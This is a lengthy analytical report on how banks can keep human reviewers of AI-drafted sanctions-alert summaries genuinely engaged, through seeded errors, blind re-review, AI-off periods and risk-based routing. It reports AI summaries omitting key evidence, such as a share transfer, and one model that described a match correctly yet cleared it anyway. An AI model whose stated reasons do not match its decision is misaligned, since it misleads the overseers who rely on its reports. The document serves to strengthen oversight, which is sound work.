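In the first design, the reviewer decides before the summary appears. Because the alert involves a shareholder, the system opens the passport, the sanctions list entry and the registry extract. The reviewer sees that the listed person's company transferred the shares a week before the listing, and records "escalate, ask who paid for them". The system then shows the summary, which reads "likely false match, clear". Because the reviewer already knows about the transfer, they can see that it is missing from the summary.

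In the second design, the reviewer starts with the tool's output, but it contains no recommendation and looks like this:

| Part of the screen | Contents |
|---|---|
| Evidence that the shareholder is the listed person | Same name, with links to the passport and the sanctions list |
| Evidence against | Born in 1973, not 1961, with links to the same two documents |
| Required but not covered | Ownership history: the summary cites no evidence. Registry extract on page 83: in the file, not cited |

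The third row shows the gap, but the reviewer still has to open page 83 and understand why the date matters. Without that row, most reviewers would clear the case, even though the screen would be accurate, balanced and fully linked.

Taken separately, the six designs would have done this:

| Design | Would it have exposed the share transfer? |
|---|---|
| Provisional decision first | Yes, if the reviewer has to open the registry extract; no, if they decide from the summary with only the recommendation hidden |
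| Evidence without a recommendation | No |
| Claims linked to passages | No |
| Evidence for and against | Only if the tool has to cover ownership as well as identity |
| List of what the tool missed | Probably, if the software builds the list from the file's index |
| Written reason for agreeing | Only if the reviewer thinks of ownership |

The first design is safer because the reviewer reads the extract before seeing anything that suggests the case is simple. If opening three documents takes five minutes, though, 40 such files would take more than three hours a day. The second design is much quicker, but only if its list stays short. A summary of a 140-page file may leave more than 130 pages uncited, and a reviewer who sees a warning about all of them will soon ignore it. The list should therefore cover only the documents the bank requires for that type of alert.

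## How can a firm tell whether its reviewers still judge for themselves?

A bank that redesigns the reviewer's screen may still not know whether reviewers read the source documents, and the records it already collects won't settle the question. A signature shows only that someone with the right login pressed "approve". A high rate of agreement with the tool's conclusions could mean that the tool is good or that reviewers have stopped reading.

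How often a reviewer agrees with the tool is a weak test of independent judgement. If a tool gets 20 of 1,000 summaries wrong, a careful reviewer who catches 16 of the errors and never objects to a correct summary agrees with the tool on 98.4% of files, compared with 100% for a reviewer who accepts everything. If the tool gets only 2 summaries wrong, even a perfect reviewer agrees on 99.8%. The override rate, the share of cases in which a reviewer rejects the tool's conclusion, is also a weak test, because someone who objected to 16 files at random would have the same rate as the careful reviewer but would probably catch none of the errors.

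The share of alerts that an analyst escalates is slightly more useful. Renshaw, Brimo and Auger (2009), in *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology*, studied a similar figure at a Montreal laboratory, where technicians search cervical smears for abnormal cells and most slides are normal. When the laboratory caught 85% of abnormal slides, technicians who flagged more slides also caught more of the abnormal ones (a correlation of 0.83). The correlation fell to 0.28 in a later period, when the laboratory caught 88%, and disappeared among a selected group who together caught 95%. Each group had only 11 to 15 technicians. Still, the results suggest that a bank should look more closely at an analyst who escalates an unusually small share of alerts, but should not be reassured by a normal share.

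To find out more, the bank needs cases with a known answer, or a second judgement that doesn't depend on the tool. It has five main options, and nobody seems to have published results for any of them in compliance.

| Measure | What it can detect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors | Reviewers who miss mistakes in a summary | Routine at airports; tested in forensic laboratories |
| Blind re-review | Real cases that reviewers wrongly cleared | Long used in cervical screening, with known flaws |
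| Periods with the AI off | Lost skill, or a change in how readily people escalate | Trials with doctors; one report of use in compliance |
| Confidence compared with accuracy | Reviewers who are sure and wrong | One experiment with programmers |
| Records of documents opened | Decisions made without the evidence | Only advised; related measures in the same experiment |

### Planting errors with a known answer

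A seeded error is a known mistake that the bank places in the work queue. Leigh Coney, the consultant quoted by American Banker, recommends seeding errors periodically, tracking whether reviewers notice them, and sharing the results anonymously with the team. For example, the bank could take a closed case like the shareholder's, change the names, delete the share transfer from the summary, and send the file to an analyst. If the analyst clears the file, the system records a miss and stops the decision from taking effect.

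Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way. Their software inserts pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of real bags, and records whether the screener spots them. At many airports, European rules require screeners who fall below a minimum score to retrain and pass a test before they return to work. The planted images also make threats less rare, which matters because people are worse at finding things they hardly ever see. One seeded error a day would give far more practice to a compliance analyst who might otherwise meet a real error only every few weeks.

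For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of these images from an airport where screeners caught 88% of planted threats. They judged 34% of the images unrealistic, for instance because a bomb seemed to pass through another object or a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would put it. Unrealistic threats are generally easier to spot, so the 88% probably overstates the share of real threats that screeners would catch. The scores still help to rank screeners, since those who find more planted threats also do better in a separate certification test.

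A bank should therefore use seeded errors mainly to compare analysts or periods, and be wary of treating the score as its real detection rate. It can also make the errors more realistic. Only 8% of the images with a threat inside a bag looked unrealistic, compared with 65% of those with a threat among loose items in a tray. The compliance equivalent of a full bag is a long file with several relatives and companies. The mix of errors also matters, because people in the greenhouse gas experiment caught wrong digits far more often than accounting errors. A bank that plants only misread dates will therefore get an inflated score.

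Reviewers can also learn to recognise the tests. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) tests screeners by sending role players through airport checkpoints with prohibited items. Grover (2016), in *Aviation Security*, told Congress that the agency had hired a contractor to repeat these tests at 40 airports where local staff had run them. At most of the airports, screeners did worse when the contractor tested them. *TSA Covert Testing*, a later audit by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), found some likely reasons. At one airport, the official in charge stood at the checkpoint during the tests. At another, a screener said that staff often knew about a test because officials always used the same bag.

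Bank analysts might recognise a seeded case because the customer has no history in any other system, or because a batch of strange files arrives on the first Monday of the month. To keep airport officers from being tipped off, the TSA's headquarters testers warned the airport's director only just before a test, ran it at several checkpoints at once and left after the first round. They also excluded results from any officer who had faced the same item before. A bank could send the same seeded case to several analysts on the same day and then retire it.

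*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center gave its own analysts 973 fictitious cases, as if they were real, between 2015 and 2018. The analysts completed 901 and recognised 51 as tests. A separate quality division, which reports directly to senior management, prepares most of the cases. It invents names and driving licence numbers, picks addresses from online maps, and copies the packaging and wording that the police use. The figures show that fictitious cases can go unnoticed, but not that using them makes anyone more accurate.

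The Houston programme also keeps its fictitious fingerprints out of state and national databases. A bank needs a similar safeguard to keep invented customers out of real suspicious activity reports.

Announced tests are easier to run but less informative. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which forensic laboratories made more false alarms and more misses on disguised samples than on ones they knew were tests. *Blind testing in firearms* also warns that analysts may behave differently when they know someone is testing them. An annual online quiz therefore measures how well an analyst can do when trying hard, which may be very different from how well they do on the thirty-fifth file of the day.

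Testing can stop without anyone deciding to stop it. Grover reports that some airports had the planted images switched off for an extended period because the software didn't work with new X-ray machines. Nearly 14% of airports reported no results for the 2013 financial year, and TSA headquarters had no process for checking whether every airport had sent its data. A bank that changes its case software could have the same problem, so someone there should count how many seeded errors reach reviewers each week.

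Spreading the errors out is probably better than running a large test every quarter. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the experiment with programmers and an AI agent, people fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain, but alertness seems to fade quickly.

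### What does 18 out of 20 mean?

Suppose a team catches 18 of 20 seeded errors. Its score is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 68% to 99%. A team with a true rate of 68% would have about a 2.5% chance of catching 18 or more, and a team with a true rate of 99% would have about the same chance of catching 18 or fewer. Rates between these limits are reasonably compatible with the result.

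| Seeded errors caught | 95% interval for the true detection rate |
|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 48% to 100% |
| 18 of 20 | 68% to 99% |
| 180 of 200 | 85% to 94% |

A perfect score on five errors is therefore weak evidence about an analyst. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 75% in the share of errors caught, a bank would need about 100 seeded errors in each period. At one error per person per day, a team of ten could reach that number in two weeks, but a single analyst would take about five months. The calculation also holds only if the seeded errors are a random sample of real ones. If the bank plants only easy errors, adding more will narrow the interval around an estimate that is too high.

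### Deciding cleared cases again

Seeded errors test only for mistakes that somebody thought to plant, but blind re-review can find others. The bank draws a random sample of cleared alerts, and a second person decides each one from the original documents without seeing the summary or the first decision. The Houston laboratory uses blind re-review in some firearms cases. The second examiner can't see the first one's notes or conclusion, and a manager records both conclusions before the two examiners discuss them.

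If the second reviewers find no wrong decision in 300 cases, the bank can be fairly confident that fewer than about 1% of its cleared alerts were wrong. With a true error rate of p, the chance of finding none in n cases is (1 - p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives:

p = 1 - 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 300 cases, the result is about 1%. That sounds reassuring, but 1% of 10,000 cleared alerts would be 100 missed problems.

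A random sample may reveal little, as the invented bank with 20 true matches among 10,000 alerts shows. Before the tool, its reviewers missed 2 true matches among about 7,990 cleared alerts. With the tool, they missed 5 among about 9,250. A random sample of 300 cleared alerts would contain none of the missed matches 93% of the time before the tool and 85% of the time with it. The bank would probably see a clean result in both periods, although its misses had more than doubled. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five, it would need to re-review about 4,200 cleared alerts.

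A random sample can rule out a very high error rate, but it is poor at finding rare errors. The bank can get more from the same effort by sampling more heavily where a miss is most likely or most harmful, such as name matches that involve a shareholder. The resulting error rate will apply only to that kind of alert.

Second reviewers also miss things, so re-checking can make first reviewers look more accurate than they are. Most American laboratories that re-examine cleared cervical smears report catching well over 95% of abnormal slides, according to Renshaw and colleagues, whereas large blinded studies put the figure at around 80%. The second look caught only about 30% of the mildly abnormal slides that the first had missed, and none of the more serious ones. To correct for this, the laboratory divides its apparent miss rate by the share of misses that the second look catches. An apparent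 miss rate of 5% becomes 5% ÷ 0.3, or about 17%, which gives a detection rate of about 83%, much closer to the blinded studies.

To make this correction, a bank needs to know how often its second reviewers catch a problem. The smear laboratories measured this in two ways. *Technological advances*, a review of cervical screening in Wales, reports that at least two laboratories mixed slides known to be abnormal into the re-review. The Montreal laboratory reversed the order of review, so that one technician looked at each slide quickly before another examined it fully without knowing the first result. The laboratory could then count how many of the abnormal slides found in the full examination had been missed in the quick look. With this correction, individual technicians' detection rates in the full examination ranged from 64% to 100%, a spread that the laboratory's average of 85% to 88% would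 have hidden.

A compliance team could mix confirmed true matches into the sample without telling the second reviewers which they are. If the second reviewers escalated only half of these matches, finding no errors in 300 cleared alerts would put the upper limit on the error rate at about 2% instead of 1%. Including true matches would also stop the reviewers from assuming that every file is harmless.

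Wales preferred a quick second look at every cleared slide to a full re-examination of 10%, because research had found the quick look at least as good at preventing missed cases. A similar check could find more misses in less time in compliance. Re-reviewing a random tenth of cleared alerts can find only about a tenth of the misses, however careful the reviewer is. At the invented bank, that would take about 460 hours at 30 minutes a file. Spending one minute on each of the 9,250 cleared alerts, just to check who had owned the shares, would take about 154 hours. If that check caught 30% of the misses, it would find about three times as many as re-reviewing a tenth of the files. Nobody has tested this in compliance, and one minute may be too short to find the registry extract unless the software opens it.

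### Switching the AI off

The bank can also withhold the summary on randomly chosen days or cases and have analysts work from the raw file. A-Team Insight's *How GenAI Is Reshaping Surveillance and Screening* reports that one panellist's firm uses "randomised AI shut-offs", along with sampling of finished work and checks on the reviewers. The aim is to stop analysts from slipping into "autopilot approval mode" and losing their knowledge. The article gives no results.

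The bank can learn from a period without the AI only if it includes some files with known problems both then and when the AI is on. It can then compare how many problem files and how many harmless files analysts escalate with and without the AI. If analysts escalate fewer of both when the AI is on, they have probably become more reluctant to escalate. If they escalate fewer problem files but just as many harmless ones, this suggests that the summaries hide problems.

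The comparison can easily mislead. Analysts know when the summary is missing and may take extra care. They also need more time, because at 30 minutes a file they can finish only about 16 in an eight-hour day. If their target stays at 40, the test will mostly measure the effect of rushing. Without a baseline from before it introduced the tool, the bank can measure how well its analysts work unaided today but not whether they have lost skill.

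Medicine has the best evidence on whether skilled people lose ability this way, and the results conflict. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors who search the bowel for growths that may turn into cancer. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before AI came into routine use, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

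*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) sets out the objections to that study. The patients examined before and after differed in ways that affect how often doctors find growths, and the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. Neither the number of growths found per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill.

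A Norwegian trial then measured how often 13 doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm before, during and after a period with AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports the results from 5,013 examinations.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
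| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group differed significantly between the first and last periods. But for the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, which is almost as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors were gaining practice over roughly two years, which could have hidden some loss, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period. Skill loss among experienced people therefore seems possible but unproven. The trial's before, during and after design is a good model for a bank that hasn't yet introduced its tool.

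There is better evidence that AI can interfere with learning a skill in the first place. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews an experiment in which high-school students with unrestricted AI did better in maths practice, but when they lost access, they did worse than students who had never had it. A tutor that guided students step by step avoided most of the harm. In another experiment, programmers with access to AI learned less about an unfamiliar software library.

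*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found that people who had AI for their first 12 problems solved fewer problems and gave up on more once the researchers removed the AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles also did worse after losing it. However, they chose whether to ask, so the weaker puzzle solvers may have asked more often.

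These experiments measured performance soon after the AI was removed, and *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* cautions that they don't establish a lasting loss. The findings are most relevant to junior analysts, who may start using summaries before they have worked through a complicated file on their own.

### How sure were they, and what did they open?

Coney recommends asking reviewers how confident they are before and after they verify the AI's work, and treating high confidence with low accuracy as a warning. A firm can compare confidence with accuracy only on seeded errors or re-reviewed cases, because otherwise it doesn't know who was right.

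The programming experiment shows why a firm can't rely on reviewers' confidence alone. Participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks (79%) where they had failed to fix a hidden defect. Their confidence hardly changed even after they saw the results of their first three tasks.

Asking people how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions worked better. The average rating was 4.14 for defects they fixed and 3.49 for those they missed. Sixteen people fixed one defect and missed another, and on average they rated themselves almost one point more thorough on the one they fixed. The ratings were informative only when researchers compared those from the same person, because some people give higher ratings than others. People would probably answer less honestly if a manager used the ratings in appraisals.

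The case system can record which documents a reviewer opened and for how long. If an analyst cleared the shareholder alert without opening the registry extract, the decision can't have been based on the analyst's own reading of it. Opening the extract doesn't prove that the analyst read it fully, because they may have looked only at the name. Analysts who know about the record can also click through every document in a few seconds.

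Time is probably more informative than clicks. The programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, but some of the extra time must have gone into making the repair. How much they typed or moved the cursor made no difference. When they succeeded, they spent a larger share of the time without typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye tracking and heart measurements didn't reliably distinguish success from failure, so a bank has little reason to use such intrusive methods.

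### What supervisors can change

When a reviewer misses a seeded error, the supervisor has to find out why. The TSA asks its testers to attribute each failure to a lack of knowledge, a lack of skill, or too little importance given to the procedure. GAO observed headquarters testers and found that they attributed most failures to the same cause, which they chose by default after ruling out the other two. A bank could make its diagnosis less arbitrary by checking the record of which documents the reviewer opened. A reviewer who never opened the registry extract may need more time or a different incentive, while one who read it and saw nothing odd needs training.

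If most of the team misses the same kind of error, the targets are a more likely cause than the people. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI output quickly. A supervisor could lower the daily target or make long files count for more. Paying for accuracy is less straightforward. A small bonus made no difference in the greenhouse gas experiment. An analyst whose pay depended on catching seeded errors could earn more by escalating everything, so any score should also count needless escalations. No study seems to have tested different targets or pay schemes with compliance reviewers.

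Feedback has a little more support. The programmers fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%), after seeing how their earlier work had turned out. Practice may explain some or all of the gain, because there was no comparison group that went without feedback. Patrick Hall, the business school's AI chief quoted by American Banker, argues that reviewers stay engaged if they feel the tool is helping them with their own work and they still make the critical decision. That is his opinion, but those conditions would be hard to meet in a job that consists of approving 40 finished summaries a day.

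Training should concentrate on compliance itself. Programmers who rated themselves as advanced fixed 57% of the hidden defects, intermediates 39% and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and more skilled people may differ in other ways. Still, the pattern supports having new analysts decide complete files from the original documents before they see any summaries, and explain to a senior colleague which facts would have changed the decision. Experienced analysts can get the same practice by working for periods with the AI off. Nobody knows how often they need it, so a bank would have to choose an interval and check with seeded errors whether their performance holds up.

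Coney also recommends rotating AI review among teams, appointing a weekly "AI skeptic" to look for errors in verification, analysing why errors were missed, and occasionally bringing in outside experts. American Banker cites no test of these recommendations. Rotation could keep people alert, but it could also move an analyst away from the kind of ownership structure they know best. Appointing a sceptic gives someone permission to slow the work down, but colleagues may then leave the checking to that person. Gaube and colleagues identified a similar risk when they applied their framework to hiring, where two people shared oversight and each might have relied on the other.

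The case for outsiders is somewhat stronger, because the TSA's contractor found weaknesses that local testers had missed. That supports using outsiders to run the tests more than using them to review cases. The bank also has to act on what they find. Grover reports that the TSA let each airport decide whether to follow the recommendations from its tests and didn't track whether anyone had carried them out.

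## Which cases need a human reviewer at all?

If a bank tests its analysts and finds that they catch few errors, it can try to improve the review or stop reviewing some cases. Some people in the field want a person to decide every alert, with AI only recommending. Others let AI close low-risk alerts and give people the rest. A more radical view is that routine review adds so little that the bank would do better to spend the money on testing its systems.

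### The case for each answer

In *Managing sanctions alert fatigue and strengthening Level 1 compliance controls*, Khan argues that an AI agent must never close an alert and that the analyst always has the final say. The Society of Corporate Compliance and Ethics, a professional body for compliance officers, published the article. Khan works in marketing for LatentBridge, a vendor. The best argument for this view is that a missed match can be a breach of the law, for which the bank has to answer. An analyst can also ask questions that the policy doesn't include, such as who paid for the shares. And a blind spot is less likely to affect every alert when ten analysts review them than when a single model does.

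But Khan also describes analysts who clear hundreds of poor matches per shift and start to rubber-stamp them. A recommendation on each alert speeds up these decisions but doesn't reduce their number. Khan claims that such tools cut false alerts by 40% to 70%, which is hard to reconcile with an agent that never closes an alert.

Panellists at an industry event covered by A-Team Insight said that AI can close low-risk, high-volume items and leave people the cases that need judgement and context. This gives analysts time to open the file in those cases. One panellist's team runs several models alongside senior analysts to find what the models miss. This is a sensible way to decide what AI may close, but the article gives no error rates from these comparisons.

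Hardly anyone in compliance seems to argue publicly for ending routine human review. The argument for ending it is that people who see mostly false alarms tire and make mistakes, and their signatures make a weak control look strong. Patrick Hall, quoted by American Banker, accepts part of this argument but wants to keep reviewers engaged, not remove them.

### How often are people wrong without AI?

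Nobody seems to have published an error rate for analysts who clear sanctions alerts unaided. The nearest figures come from online shopping fraud. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022), three professional fraud analysts judged real transactions from a large retailer. Without a risk score, they caught 48.6% of the frauds and wrongly flagged 18.7% of the legitimate purchases. With the score, they caught 49.3% and wrongly flagged 12%, and their average time per transaction fell from 79 to 51 seconds.

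These cases were hard because the retailer's software had already approved the 82% of transactions with the lowest scores and declined the riskiest 3%, so the analysts saw only those in between. An ordinary false match of names should be easier to judge. The 48.6% is also imprecise, because 500 transactions with a fraud rate of 15% include only about 75 frauds. The analysts always worked without the score first, so practice may explain some of the later improvement. In an earlier experiment with the same analysts, *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), the score made them less accurate, but half of the transactions in that test were fraudulent, far more than normal.

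Even with these reservations, a bank can't assume that a person who opens the file will catch nearly everything.

The share of false alerts also matters because it determines how many alerts reviewers must check to find each real match. This share varies widely. Analysts at OCBC confirmed 61% of alerts about money mules under the old rules, while 15% of the transactions that the retailer's analysts reviewed were fraudulent. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) describes sanctions alerts as almost all false but gives no measured share. A bank should work out its own figure for each type of alert before it decides how many to review.

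Better screening could remove many false alerts before anyone reviews them. In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Allen and Hatfield (2025) compared language models with the software that banks normally use to match similar spellings. On pairs of company names and addresses, the language models produced 92% fewer false matches and found 11% more true ones than the best conventional method. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026) reports a score of up to 99.0% for language models, against 91.3% for an older rule-based matcher, on a measure that combines missed and false matches. Neither result shows that AI beats analysts, because Allen and Hatfield did not compare the models with people, and *OpenSanctions Pairs* used analysts' judgements as the right answers.

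### What happened when AI cleared the alerts

Huyut, who works for a Turkish bank, ran what seems to be the only public test of AI on the first reviewer's job. The test used 7,103 entries from the British and EU sanctions lists and 12,200 invented customers. Of the customers, 1,200 were listed people with altered spellings or slightly different dates of birth, and the rest were innocent. Three language models that a bank can run on its own computers received each alert, along with a written policy that allowed them to clear it only if the date of birth clearly conflicted with the list or the name was clearly different.

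The models wrongly cleared between 17 and 24 of the 1,097 listed people who had raised an alert, or about 2%. A fixed rule that compared only the dates cleared none of them. But the rule escalated 298 of the 1,653 innocent customers with alerts, while the models escalated 206, 86 and 7. The models saved most of this work by distinguishing different surnames from different spellings of the same surname, which the rule can't do.

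Each model failed differently. DeepSeek's model treated small date discrepancies as conflicts, contrary to the policy. Google's Gemma mistook typing errors and changes in word order for different names. In 17 of its 24 errors, Alibaba's Qwen described the match correctly but cleared it anyway, so a reviewer who read only its reasons would have found nothing wrong with them.

The models were of moderate size and ran without extended reasoning, so stronger ones might do better. The test also shows that shifting resources from review to testing has risks. A programming error had given 21 listed people dates that really did conflict with the list. All three models passed the safety test that Huyut had registered in advance when those people were included, but failed it when they were excluded. Huyut found the error only because the date rule had missed people it was certain to catch if the data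 were correct.

The shareholder case shows a larger limitation of the test, which didn't cover who controls the shares. The date rule, which missed nobody in the test, would close that alert at once because 1973 and 1961 conflict. The evidence therefore supports automating identity checks but doesn't address ownership.

### Do people and AI do better together?

A person who decides with an AI recommendation usually does better than a person alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined results from 420 papers, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also measured AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone.

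The average combines gains and losses. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that in the same team's 2024 analysis, mostly of older systems, a person and AI together beat the better of the two alone by 0.46 when the person was better, and fell short by 0.54 when the AI was better. Mandatory review should therefore help with the parts of a case that analysts do better than the tool, and may do harm elsewhere. Nobody has measured which parts those are in compliance. Software is probably better at comparing dates, and an experienced analyst at assessing a suspicious share transfer, but that is a guess.

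A study of radiologists described in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* gives one reason for the shortfall. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgement, and didn't account for both being based on the same image. An analyst who sees two different birth years and then reads "likely false match" might similarly take the AI's conclusion as independent confirmation, although it is based on the same two dates.

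These results are stronger evidence against having a person approve every recommendation than against involving people at all. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of the task, although this comparison was exploratory and other differences between the studies could explain it. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the studies behind the 2024 paper and found that human–AI combinations tended to do better when people got feedback on outcomes, which compliance reviewers rarely get.

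In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested several ways of dividing work between people and an AI. Members of the American public judged whether statements from Wikipedia were true, with or without seeing GPT-4o's (a 2024 model) estimate of the probability that they were true. In some arrangements, the AI judged the statements it was confident about and people judged the rest.

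| Who decided | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate for every statement | 72.3% |
| AI alone | about 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

Dividing the statements between the AI and people worked best, and showing people the AI's estimate for the statements it was uncertain about added almost nothing. When the AI was confident, people would have done better to follow it. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best division would be negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

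This is good evidence for letting AI close some cases, but two features of the experiment don't apply to a bank. The experiment counted both kinds of error equally, while a bank would accept many needless escalations to avoid one missed match. The AI's probabilities were also reliable because the researchers had adjusted them against thousands of statements with known answers. A bank has plenty of false alerts for making this adjustment but very few confirmed matches.

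### What does the checking cost?

McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* puts human oversight at 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of an AI customer-service agent in banking. A letter to the editor in The Business Times, *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* (2026), quotes the figure. McKinsey bases it on its own analysis and doesn't publish the data. The figure excludes fixed costs such as infrastructure, and it covers customer service, not compliance.

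Oversight's percentage of the total cost is also a poor measure of whether oversight is too expensive. If oversight costs 75 cents and the model's computing costs 25 cents, halving the price of computing raises oversight's share from 75% to 86%, even though the reviewers do the same work.

McKinsey's other example, customer onboarding, is closer to compliance. McKinsey expects specialists to review 10% to 20% of an agent's runs, and estimates that the full cost of opening an account can fall from $50–150 to $10–30. That saving presumably depends on nobody reviewing the other 80% to 90%.

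At the other extreme is Hall's loan example, in which an agent works for three minutes and checking its work takes 11 hours. Doing the job by hand would probably be quicker. Hall made up the example to illustrate a risk, but it is a good reason to ask a vendor whether its claimed time savings include the checking.

### Sorting cases by risk

The letter in The Business Times proposes matching oversight to risk, based on customer impact, the value at stake, reversibility and uncertainty. A large transfer to a new counterparty may need a human reviewer, while assembling documents may not. Singapore's SAFR framework uses similar factors to decide when an agent must wait for approval.

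A simple formula shows how these factors fit together. Reviewing a case is worth the cost when:

p × h × L > c

Here p is the probability that the tool is about to clear a real match, h is the probability that the reviewer would catch it, L is the loss if nobody does, and c is the cost of the review, including any needless escalations it causes. Uncertainty raises p. A large payment, a serious effect on a customer or an action the bank can't reverse raises L.

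Suppose a review costs £25 and the reviewer catches half of the real matches, about the same rate as the fraud analysts. Suppose also that a missed match costs £320,000, the size of Bank of Scotland's fine before its discount for self-reporting. Review then pays for itself if more than one in 6,400 of the alerts the tool would clear is a real match. On these figures, a bank would need to be confident that the rate is lower than that before letting AI close sanctions alerts without review. Most missed matches don't lead to a fine of that size, so the true break-even point may be quite different.

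The usual lists of risk factors leave out the reviewer's chance of catching an error (h), which can matter more than the factors they include. An analyst who reads only a summary that omits the share transfer has almost no chance of catching the problem, so the review is hardly worth doing, however serious the case is. A bank that sends its riskiest cases to people therefore gains little unless those people open the file.

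### When the sorting depends on the same summary

The tool's own output often determines how risky a case looks. If the summary omits something and makes the shareholder alert look like a simple name match, the system closes the alert and no reviewer gets a chance to notice the omission. If a person decided every alert, someone would at least see the case.

A second AI that scores the first one's work doesn't reliably identify which cases can skip human review. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, studied a system in which one model answered questions about financial reports and another scored the answers. They wanted no more than 5% of the answers that skipped human review to be wrong. Simple rules that let answers with consistently high scores skip review either broke this limit or let at most 1.3% of all answers skip it.

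Cho and Sun did better by having experts judge a sample of the answers that each candidate rule would release. They then used only the rules for which the sample gave strong statistical evidence of an error rate below 5%. As the experts judged more answers, the share that could skip review rose from 2.5% to about 24%, with an error rate of around 1.2%.

A bank could copy the method, but it should apply the limit to the share of true matches that the tool clears, not to its overall error rate. At the invented bank with 20 true matches among 10,000 alerts, a tool that cleared every alert would miss every match but be wrong only 0.2% of the time, well within a 5% limit. The bank can estimate the share of true matches cleared only by using cases whose answers it already knows. The guarantee no longer holds if the model, the instructions or the mix of cases changes.

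It is safer to sort cases by facts that don't come from the summary, such as the type of alert or the size of the payment, as in Jersey's guidance. Huyut suggests having a fixed rule compare the dates, a model judge only the names, and a person decide any doubtful cases, but did not test this combination. A bank could also send every match with a shareholder to an analyst who opens the ownership documents. If 1,000 of 10,000 alerts involve shareholders and each review takes 30 minutes, this would take 500 hours, a tenth of the time needed to review every alert. Sorting this way still protects the bank only against risks that the rule writers anticipated.

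### What a random sample can catch

The usual reply is to have people check a random sample of the alerts that AI has closed. Huyut agrees that the sample should come from closed alerts, because a person will see the escalated ones anyway. Sampling is good at finding mistakes that the tool repeats. If an instruction makes the tool leave out former shareholders, the same error will appear in many files, and one of them will eventually be sampled. The table is based on the assumptions that the bank checks 5% of closed alerts and that the checker, working from the original documents, always spots the error.

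| Wrongly closed alerts with the same cause | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 60 | 95% |

Sampling will therefore miss a one-off mistake, such as a single misread registry extract, 19 times out of 20. A repeated mistake may still affect dozens of customers before anyone notices. By then the bank may have opened the accounts and made payments it can't recover, so sampling is much better suited to decisions that the bank can reverse.

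Sampling also can't show that a type of alert is safe enough to leave to AI if the bank needs a very low error rate. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 6,400 closed alerts was a real match, the bank would have to check about 19,200 of them and find no errors, which would take 9,600 hours.

A sample of closed alerts cannot include customers who never triggered one. In Huyut's test, the screening software raised no alert for 83 of the 1,200 listed people, more than three times as many as any of the models wrongly cleared. Most of the 83 had Arabic names in Turkish spelling. A bank with many such customers would probably prevent more breaches by improving its name matching than by adding reviewers.
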